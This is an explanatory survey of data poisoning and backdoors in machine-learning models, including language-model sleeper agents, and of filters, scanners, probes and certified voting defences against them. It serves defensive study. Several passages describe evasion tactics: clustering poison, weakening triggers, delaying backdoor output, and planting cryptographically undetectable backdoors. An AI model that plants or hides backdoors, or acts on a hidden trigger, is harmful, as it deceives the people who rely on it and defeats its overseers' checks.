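Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks against five filters that each discarded the most suspicious 5 percent of every class. Two were versions of the sphere and slab filters. The others removed examples that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, examples that didn't follow the main patterns of variation in the data, and examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and could add poison equal to at most 3 percent of the clean data.

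Their attacks group the poison tightly. A false example surrounded by copies of itself has very close neighbours, and a model tends to fit a whole cluster when it would ignore a single point. The six false messages at 14 escaped relabelling in the same way. Grouping does little to weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the two-class linear models they studied and a fixed filter with a suitably simple shape, copies of only two distinct examples, one for each class, can have the same effect on the model as any larger variety of poison. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker can get around that by adding a little random variation to the copies.

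Grouping doesn't fool the sphere and slab filters, because a small amount of poison hardly moves the class centres. For these, the attack searches only among examples that the filters accept. The fastest version begins by choosing *decoy parameters*, a set of model parameters that fit the clean training data fairly well but make many mistakes on the test data. It then looks for acceptable poison that would make training stop at those parameters, where the gradients cancel out:

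Σ ∇loss on clean examples + Σ ∇loss on poison = 0

Fixing the parameters in advance avoids retraining the model for every candidate. On the Enron email dataset, this method took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17 percent, while a method based on influence functions took 286 minutes.

The table sets these results beside the earlier bounds. "Poison" is the number of added examples as a percentage of the clean ones.

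| Study | Data | Centre of the filters | Poison | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Digits 1 and 7 | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| | Digits 1 and 7 | From poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| | Dogs and fish | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| | Dogs and fish | From poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| | IMDB reviews | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| Koh and colleagues | Digits 1 and 7 | From poisoned data | 3% | 1% | little change |
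| | Dogs and fish | From poisoned data | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| | Enron emails | From poisoned data | 3% | 3% | 24% |
| | IMDB reviews | From poisoned data | 3% | 12% | 29% |

Both papers found that filters protect the digits against small amounts of poison and that text is much easier to attack. They differ mainly in their lessons for defenders. The bounds can help a defender choose between filters for a known dataset. The filters stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tested, but the new attacks show that such filters may still fail.

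The later attacks also assume that the attacker knows the whole training set and the test set, which few attackers would. The researchers represented each email or review as a list of word counts, so the poison might not correspond to any sentence that a person would write. They were interested in datasets too large for anyone to read, but a nurse looking through a few thousand patient messages might well notice twenty copies of the same nonsense.

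### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Sanitisation gets harder in a different way when the data is the training text of a large language model. Take a filter that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean documents and correctly flags 90 percent of poisoned ones. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 + 250 × 0.9 ≈ 1,000,225

documents. Only 225 of these would be poison, or about one in 4,400. Nobody could check the flags by hand to learn whether there had been an attack.

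Discarding all million would remove only a thousandth of the data, which a developer could probably accept if the losses were spread evenly. But a filter that looks for unusual text is likely to remove rare languages, odd formatting and obscure subjects at a higher rate, and this could include the few pages about a rare disease.

The filter would still force an attacker to supply more poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 didn't, so removing 225 of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. An attacker who expected the filter could submit 2,500 documents and have about 250 left. As with the risk score, where the number of examples needed rose from two to ten, the protection depends on how easily the attacker can supply more.

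The more elaborate methods don't scale well to this amount of text. RONI would require at least a billion extra rounds of training. Grouping the documents by website would reduce the number, but each comparison would still require training another language model or relying on a small one as a proxy. Grouping would also fail against an attacker who posts comments on thousands of websites, because almost all the text from each site would be clean.

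Developers filter web text heavily, though mainly for quality. The filters in Graf and colleagues' tests rejected most of the planted comments, although they weren't designed to find poison. But a quality filter keeps fluent, informative writing, so a well-written paragraph containing a false dose could easily pass.

### What governments ask for

Official guidance emphasises knowing where data came from. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The voluntary guidance advises organisations to record the origin of their data and each later change in a signed log that nobody can rewrite. It also recommends checksums or cryptographic hashes to confirm that files haven't changed in storage or in transit, digital signatures to confirm who made a revision,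 and anomaly detection before training.

For the hospital, these measures would make it much harder for an outsider to alter a stored file unnoticed. They wouldn't stop the contracted labeller, whose false labels would have a valid signature. But the signature would show which labels to test together, and the IBM method depends on that kind of record.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers to manage where their data comes from and how they collect, label and clean it, and to make their datasets as free of errors as possible. Article 15 explicitly mentions poisoning and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components. Neither article sets a detection rate or specifies which attacks a filter must withstand.

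These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and the second to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An urgency classifier could fall into either group, depending on what the hospital uses it for and how its supplier markets it.

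## Can poisoning be detected during or after training?

A filter that runs before training can compare only the messages. After the hospital has trained a model on them, a filter can also compare the numbers the model computes for each message. Poisoned examples that blend in as text or pixels often stand out in these numbers, because training makes a network respond strongly to whatever helps it predict the labels, and a trigger helps a great deal.

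In BadNets, a stop sign with a yellow note on it is falsely labelled "speed limit". In raw pixels, differences in lighting, angle and background far outweigh the small note, but much of that irrelevant variation is gone by the network's last hidden layer. The network classifies a real speed limit sign by features such as its digits, and it gives the poisoned sign the same classification based on the features of a stop sign together with the note. The two signs therefore have different *activations*, the numbers that the network's units produce for an input, even though they share a label.

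### Two groups under one label

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that uses this difference and needs no trusted set. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it again and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then groups these records by label, reduces each one to ten numbers and splits each class into two clusters.

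The software always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to work out whether one of them is poison. The paper's most reliable test trains a new network without the suspect cluster, has it classify the examples in that cluster, and computes

score = l / p

Here l is the number of examples that the new network gives their original label, and p is the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 suggests poison, because a network that never trained on the examples puts more of them in another class than in their original one. In ten comparisons, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. A test that needs less computation, which measures how cleanly the two clusters separate, was less reliable. It gave the same value for a class of warning signs with and without poison.

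When 10 percent of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean data with 99.97 percent accuracy, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the attacker had signed positive reviews "travelerthehorse" and labelled them negative. Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether the method would split the class by digit instead of separating poisoned from clean data, but accuracy stayed at about 99.9 percent.

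Those are excellent results for large amounts of poison with false labels. Clean-label poison is harder to detect. For example, a network trained without the patient's invented emergencies would presumably still classify them as urgent, so they would score well above 1 and be mistaken for clean data.

The activations also don't separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel in a small colour photograph, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that the method can't reliably distinguish clean images from triggered ones when the backdoor arose by accident in ordinary training. In that test, many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones.

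### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues proposed a related method, *spectral signatures*, in 2018. It uses the same kind of activations but gives each example a score instead of a cluster:

score(x) = ((φ(x) − μ) · v)²

φ(x) is the list of activations for example x, μ is the average for its class, and v is the direction in which the activations of that class vary most. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. This requires the training data and a trained network, plus a guess at how much poison there could be, because the method doesn't determine how many examples to remove.

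The method works when the poison is what makes the class vary most. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned example lies a distance d from the average clean one. The poison then adds

ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between them. Let d be 10, and let the clean examples have a variance of 4 along that line and 5 in some unrelated direction. With 10 percent poison, the variance along the line rises by 9 to 13, so v points towards the poison. With 0.1 percent, it rises to only 4.1. The unrelated direction now has the most variance, and the defender removes harmless examples.

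The signal that spectral signatures rely on gets weaker as a language model's training set grows, because the 250 or so documents that can create a backdoor make up a smaller share of the data. Activation clustering probably has the same weakness, because a two-way split of a very large class would tend to follow some natural division in it rather than separate out the poisoned examples.

An attacker who knows about either method can try to make the poison's activations resemble those of the class it was placed in. Chen and colleagues argue that a labeller or data supplier doesn't control the network's design or training settings, and so can't predict its activations well enough to do this. They also argue that the attacker might have to alter later inputs just as carefully, which would defeat the purpose of a convenient trigger such as a sticky note. They see no obvious way around their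 method but call for further work. Their argument doesn't apply to a dishonest model supplier, who controls training, and they exclude that attacker from their threat model.

### Dropping examples during training

Defenders can also act before training ends. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) observed that most of the poison in a clean-label attack may have no effect. They searched 500 images poisoned by gradient matching for the smallest subset that still made the attack work on a network trained from scratch, and found that about 8 percent of the images were enough.

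When an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, only a few of the poisoned images can be made to produce nearly the same gradient as the falsely labelled target, and these are the effective ones. During training, their gradients move away from those of their class. Each image starts from a different original picture and its gradient follows a different path, so for a while these gradients aren't close to each other either. The network's loss on these images isn't especially high, and discarding the examples with the highest loss mostly removes clean ones.

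The team's method, EPIC, uses this isolation. It trains normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 passes through the data. Then, every few passes, it picks representative examples in each class so that every other example's gradient is close to that of at least one representative. It assigns each example to its nearest representative and deletes any representative with no other examples assigned to it. EPIC needs the training data and control of training, but no trusted set.

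The table compares defences against gradient matching, using 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and 200 passes of training. The percentage after the name "EPIC" is the share of examples it picks as representatives.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 94.95 | 1:18 |
| Spectral signatures | 10 | 92.99 | 3:22 |
| Activation clustering | 11 | 90.88 | 2:33 |
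| EPIC, 10% | 2.3 | 92.50 | 1:50 |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7 | 87.05 | 1:28 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods because they were designed to find backdoors. With only 40 passes of training, spectral signatures reduced the attack's success rate from 25 to 17 percent, while activation clustering reduced it to 9 percent but also reduced accuracy by more than eight points.

EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, cutting its success rate from 78.5 percent to 11.6 percent. Like the filters that run before training, EPIC also deletes some unusual but unpoisoned examples.

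To get past EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisoned examples whose gradients stay close together. Yang and colleagues argue that optimising for this would take too much computation and might weaken the attack. They also report that starting from similar pictures isn't enough, though they leave a more careful choice of pictures to future work. They assume an attacker who knows the defence, but their comparisons used existing attacks that were not designed to beat EPIC. Simpler poison might get past EPIC without being adapted. Fifty messages with the same odd phrase and label would probably have similar gradients and so would never become isolated.

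### Working backwards to a trigger

A hospital that downloads a finished model has no training data to cluster or delete. It can instead try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 for image classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that sends every image to a given class. For each class t, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that minimise

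average loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ · |m|

The mask m determines which pixels the pattern covers, |m| is the mask's total size, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large masks. Making a clean model classify every picture as a "speed limit" sign should require covering much of each picture, but if the model has a backdoor for that class, a patch the size of a sticky note is enough. Suppose the smallest masks for five classes cover 95, 100, 102, 108 and 20 pixels. The class with the 20-pixel mask is the likely target, and the recovered patch is a guess at the trigger.

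The search requires the model's parameters and a small set of clean images. It also needs enough classes to establish what mask size is normal. The hospital's urgency classifier has only two, so if one mask were much smaller than the other, nobody could tell which was abnormal.

An attacker can avoid Neural Cleanse by using a trigger other than a small patch that works on every image. *BEAGLE* (2023) notes this limit, and that a later scanner, ABS, also handles triggers that work on particular classes and triggers that change the whole picture, like a colour filter. *BEAGLE* improves such scanners by first studying samples of known attacks. If past triggers were all a single colour, the scanner can leave multicoloured patches out of its search. This assumes that the samples include every type of backdoor the scanner will be used to find.

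### Disturbing the input

*STRIP*, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, checks each input as it arrives. The defender makes many copies of the input, blends each with a different clean image and compares the model's answers. A blended photograph of a stop sign should produce a variety of answers. If the answer hardly changes, something in the input may be overriding everything else. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

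H = −Σ p · log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to each class. For text, the defender could replace words instead of blending pictures. If the urgency classifier gives "urgent" an average probability of 0.6 across the altered copies of a message, H is about 0.67. If it gives 0.99 to every copy that still contains a certain phrase, H is about 0.06.

This test needs the model's output probabilities and some clean inputs, but not its parameters or training data, so it could suit a rented classifier. The defender chooses the false-positive rate in advance. If 99 percent of the clean scores are above the cut-off, for example, about 1 percent of ordinary messages would raise an alarm. Some of these false alarms would be real emergencies, because a message that describes crushing chest pain in every sentence would also stay "urgent" after heavy editing.

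A trigger that works only on certain kinds of input can defeat the test, because blending or replacing words may destroy the content that the trigger depends on. The 2021 overview describes these backdoors as stealthier than ones that work on any input. It also covers a defence for them, but that defence needs the training data, which a hospital with a downloaded or rented model doesn't have.

### The TrojAI programme

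The largest independent test of such detectors was the TrojAI programme, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models, including image classifiers, game-playing systems and, later, language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the defender had other models for comparison. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computing time but was arguably more successful in the competitions, especially as models grew.

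The programme came to rely heavily on ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time, the best detectors from four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker triggers, and some ROC-AUCs fell, in the worst case to about 0.5. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker triggers had lowered the median ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

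An attacker who can send the hospital a message every day might settle for a trigger that works half the time instead of 95 percent of the time, and the lower success rate could also help them avoid detection. Reese and colleagues mention no tested remedy, but they found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

False positives remained a problem throughout the programme, according to its report. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. ROC-AUC doesn't show how many clean models a detector would wrongly flag at the cut-off a hospital might use. The detectors were also sensitive to the learning rate and number of training passes used to train each model, and many were tuned to a particular round. The programme didn't cover models with more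 than 7 billion parameters. Its report lists cryptographic backdoors, which are built to resist detection, among the problems for future research.

### Getting a model to repeat its poison

Trigger reconstruction is difficult for language models because the search has to cover sequences of tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this to narrow the search in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model's files, with no prior knowledge of the trigger or what the backdoor does.

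The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue from there, 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often fills the gap with one of its poisoned training examples, trigger included. Software then picks out strings that recur across the outputs and tries pieces of them as triggers in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger:

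- the model largely ignores the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt;
- the output becomes much more predictable;
- the output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models required a closer match. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a different method to an open model with a similar backdoor, whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. Such phrases might still give an auditor a useful lead.

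According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none. The Microsoft scanner also recovered working triggers from most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code.

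Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss some other backdoor types, and can't examine a model that customers reach only through an online service. An attacker could therefore choose a behaviour with varied wording. A backdoor that recommended the wrong drug in natural prose would probably resemble the insecure-code cases, where Bullwinkel and colleagues found weaker internal signs, more than the fixed-output ones. They also assumed the attacker had planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to poison in the pretraining data. Microsoft treats the scanner as one defence among several.

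*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in a model's parameters. In its worked example, the method scored all 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary and ranked "ledger" first. The real trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and an auditor could plausibly guess the rest by trying likely phrases.

### How much does the defender have to know?

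Microsoft's scanner requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, argues that defenders need this knowledge. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has, in a sense, a trigger. Ordinary models contain many harmless rules like this, so a search for any conditional behaviour should produce many false alarms. The 13 clean models are some evidence against that prediction, but too few to settle it.

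In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some stopped refusing harmful requests after a trigger, some labelled harmful prompts as safe, and others became negative in tone. For most of the models, 10 percent of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, far more than many attackers could manage.

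Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that bypass a model's restrictions without using the backdoor. A much simpler method tested about 24,000 random tokens, along with the real trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

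However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million trials. Testing every two-token phrase from the same list would take about 86 billion trials, and many triggers are longer than two tokens. One type of backdoor in the collection has no trigger word; the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns a certain famous person. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they suggest that an unusually easy-to-jailbreak model deserves suspicion even if nobody can find the trigger.

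### Watching for an active backdoor

If a scan finds nothing, the hospital can still monitor the model while people use it. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. One way to build it is to average the activations when the backdoor is active, average them when it isn't, and subtract:

w = average(h, active) − average(h, inactive)

For a new input with activations h, the score w · h is high if they resemble the active cases.

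The TrojAI evaluators trained probes to detect the backdoors in 40 language models, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the best layer for each backdoor, judged on the test data. The average was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to produce the unwanted text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. An attacker could therefore make a backdoor harder to detect by training the behaviour to appear less immediately. The evaluators also needed examples with the real trigger to train the probes, which a defender wouldn't normally have.

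Probes trained without the trigger have also done well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. Probes trained on examples containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour still identified triggered inputs with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender can't expect to have. This is a serious problem for vetting a model before use, but it matters less for monitoring, since the attacker has to supply the trigger.

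*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into many separate features, to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

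All these methods need access to the model's internal numbers, but a hospital that rents its language model could check only the answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, compare the meaning of a model's answers with a baseline and add test questions to see whether its behaviour has changed. In tests on one model with 8 billion parameters, their system caught 85 percent of the backdoored responses with no false positives and took less than a second per query. A backdoor that changed only the dose in an otherwise ordinary answer might well escape this kind of test, because the answer's overall meaning would change very little.

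## Can a system be guaranteed against poisoning, or repaired after it?

Any detector can miss some poison. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that an output cannot change if the attacker controls no more than a stated amount of data, so it doesn't depend on finding the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the average damage to simple classifiers. A newer method, voting among many models, gives a separate guarantee for each answer and works with deep networks.

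### Fifty models and one answer

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into k separate parts, train one model on each, and return the models' most common answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. Inserting an example therefore doesn't move any others, so it changes only one model's training data and at most one vote.

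Suppose the hospital trains 50 urgency classifiers this way. For one patient's message, 36 vote "urgent" and 14 vote "routine". In the worst case, every false example that an attacker inserts reaches a different "urgent" voter and switches its vote. Ten false examples leave a majority of 26 to 24. An eleventh makes it 25 to 25, and the answer then depends on how the system breaks ties. In general, the vote withstands

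⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. For 36 to 14, this gives 11 or 10. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a guarantee of ten covers only five altered messages.

The hospital doesn't need clean data to calculate this number. If an attacker has already inserted up to ten messages and the vote is 36 to 14, the models would have given the same answer without them. That answer could still be wrong, since models trained on clean data make mistakes too. The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger alone wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

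### The cost of the guarantee

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. "Certified changes" is the number of insertions and deletions the vote could withstand while provably classifying half of the test images correctly.

| Data | Models | Certified changes | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Average accuracy of one model (%) |
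|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9 | 77.0 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5 | 23.2 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2 | 73.9 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9 | 35.6 |

With k models, the guarantee can never exceed k/2 changes, so a high guarantee needs many models. But each extra model leaves less data for the others. Digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 50 models is protected against nine changes in a training set of 50,000. Each model has about 1,000 images to learn from, and the vote is only 70 percent accurate, compared with about 95 percent for the undefended network in Yang and colleagues' tests.

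The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be split among them. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models withstood 392 false labels with 89 percent accuracy. This method would suit the hospital if it trusted its messages and worried only about the contracted labeller.

Rare cases remain a problem because a symptom that appears in 20 training messages can reach at most 20 of the 50 models, so most of the models that vote are trained without it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out more generally that partition voting assumes common features are enough for good accuracy, and that in real datasets they often aren't.

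With large language models, guaranteeing an answer against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would require at least 500 models that all agreed. If 260 billion tokens of training text were split equally among 500 models, each would get only 520 million. The developer would also have to run all 500 to produce every answer.

A better voting scheme may not help much. If a model needs n examples to learn a task, N examples can support about N/n voters, and the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of voters. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A constant factor can still matter in practice, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains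 stronger guarantees by using each example in several models.

### Improvements in 2026

Controlling a model's vote often takes more than the one bad example that the original proof assumes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest an attacker would need to overturn the vote. In the hospital's 36-to-14 vote, the attacker has to switch at least 11 models. If each takes at least three false labels to switch, the attack needs at least 33.

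With this method, 10 models on CIFAR-10 could withstand up to 26.5 percent more false labels, in the median case, than 1,000 models, so there is much less reason to train so many. However, the method covers only false labels, and the main tests used infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation that makes an exact calculation possible.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models, which produce long answers one token at a time. It distinguishes *stability*, a guarantee that the attacker can't change the output at all, from *validity*, a guarantee that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose 50 models vote on a dose, with 26 votes for 5 mg, 22 for 10 mg and 2 for 50 mg. Two switched votes could tie the two lower doses, but the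 attacker would have to switch at least 15 for 50 mg to tie for first place.

Ghitu and Wicker certified that some *tool calls*, the commands a language model sends to other software, would remain valid even if an attacker changed up to 0.5 percent of the training data. In tests against backdoor attacks, voting among many models cut the attack success rate from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. Running many models for every answer is still slow. Training only part of each model speeds this up but weakens the guarantee. If the models all start from the same pretrained model, they would also share any poison in it.

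Partitioning is even harder when examples depend on each other, as in a network of linked records. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that simply splitting such data seriously reduces accuracy, and a modified method restores it to about 70–80 percent. When both labels and links could be poisoned, the method gave almost no usable guarantee against even one change.

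### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in practice. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the amount requested.

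One of their constructions uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the finished model. The model gives whatever answer the company wants if an application contains a valid signature hidden in its smallest digits, and behaves normally otherwise. A bank that can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find an application that the backdoored model treats differently from the original. Seeing some backdoored applications wouldn't help the bank make another.

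The second construction withstands even a defender who has the model's parameters and all the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers it starts from. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from genuine ones unless it can also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof covers two simple types of model, one based on random features and one with a single hidden layer, rather than the deep networks that a hospital would probably buy. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models.

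Both of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions require control of training or of the finished model, so the hospital's model supplier could use them but its labeller could not. Goldwasser and colleagues think an attacker who relied on poisoned data would probably be detectable.

Kaneko has since proved a related result for attackers who control only labels. If training on labelled examples can teach a model when to activate a backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models learned the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted combination of all 16 numbers,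 neither side's models did better than guessing, so the attack also failed.

But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, and a hospital that hasn't yet noticed an attack has none. Kaneko found that an existing trigger-reconstruction method could supply them for fairly simple triggers. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the content of their poison, for example by gradient matching.

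The bank may still be able to block a backdoor it can't detect. It could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, although this would make training much more expensive. It could also add random noise to each application before classifying it, which might destroy the hidden signature. That works only if the bank knows roughly how large the hidden change is, because a company that expects the noise can make its change larger. A little extra training on clean data is less promising, since Goldwasser and colleagues designed a version of the signature backdoor that survives it.

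### When is a trigger just a feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues identify a different limit, which doesn't depend on cryptography. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. A model trained on these pictures tended to classify other animals as cats when they wore hats. Similar pictures could occur in clean data, since some cats do wear hats in photographs. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier, trained on data nobody had tampered with, label the picture "tennis ball".

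Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without further assumptions about the data or the attack. If the hospital's classifier rates every message with "crushing" in it as urgent, a patient may have planted the word, or the word may be a good sign of a heart attack. Every detector in the earlier sections makes an assumption to get around this. For example, Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and activation clustering assumes that the poison forms its own group inside the network.

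Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding an example with the trigger changes the model's behaviour more than adding an example with any other feature. To measure this, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each example affected the others. They then removed the most suspicious tenth of the examples and trained again.

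Without a defence, eight versions of the attack reduced accuracy on images with the trigger to between 11 and 76 percent. With the detector, it was between 83 and 85 percent in every case. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three points. Against one of the attacks with false labels, activation clustering and spectral signatures left accuracy on images with the trigger at 11 and 13 percent.

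The detector failed at first in one test with a lot of poison. Each half of the data already contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger looked weak. Using smaller samples fixed this. A hospital probably couldn't train 100,000 networks, but the experiment shows that detection can still work despite the argument. The argument does mean that a defender has to choose an assumption and accept that an attacker may violate it. Provenance can help, because a record can show who added the "crushing" messages when the messages themselves don't.

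### Finding the responsible data

Once the hospital knows that its classifier has gone wrong, it has to find out which data caused the problem. Influence functions, which attackers can use to design poison, can also help the hospital estimate how much each training message contributed to a wrong output. It can then examine the highest-ranked messages. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses this approach to trace poison before removing its effects.

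When several hospitals train a model together, each may see only part of the data. For this kind of joint training, *UTrace* (2024) examines scores that estimate how the model would behave without a given participant's contribution. These scores can detect backdoors even when several participants supply the poisoned data. They become unreliable when removing clean data would have nearly the same effect as removing poisoned data.

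### Retraining and rollback

If the hospital has found all the poisoned data, it can delete that data and retrain from scratch, which removes the poison's influence completely. Retraining may take only minutes for a small urgency classifier, but for a large language model it could mean repeating months of work.

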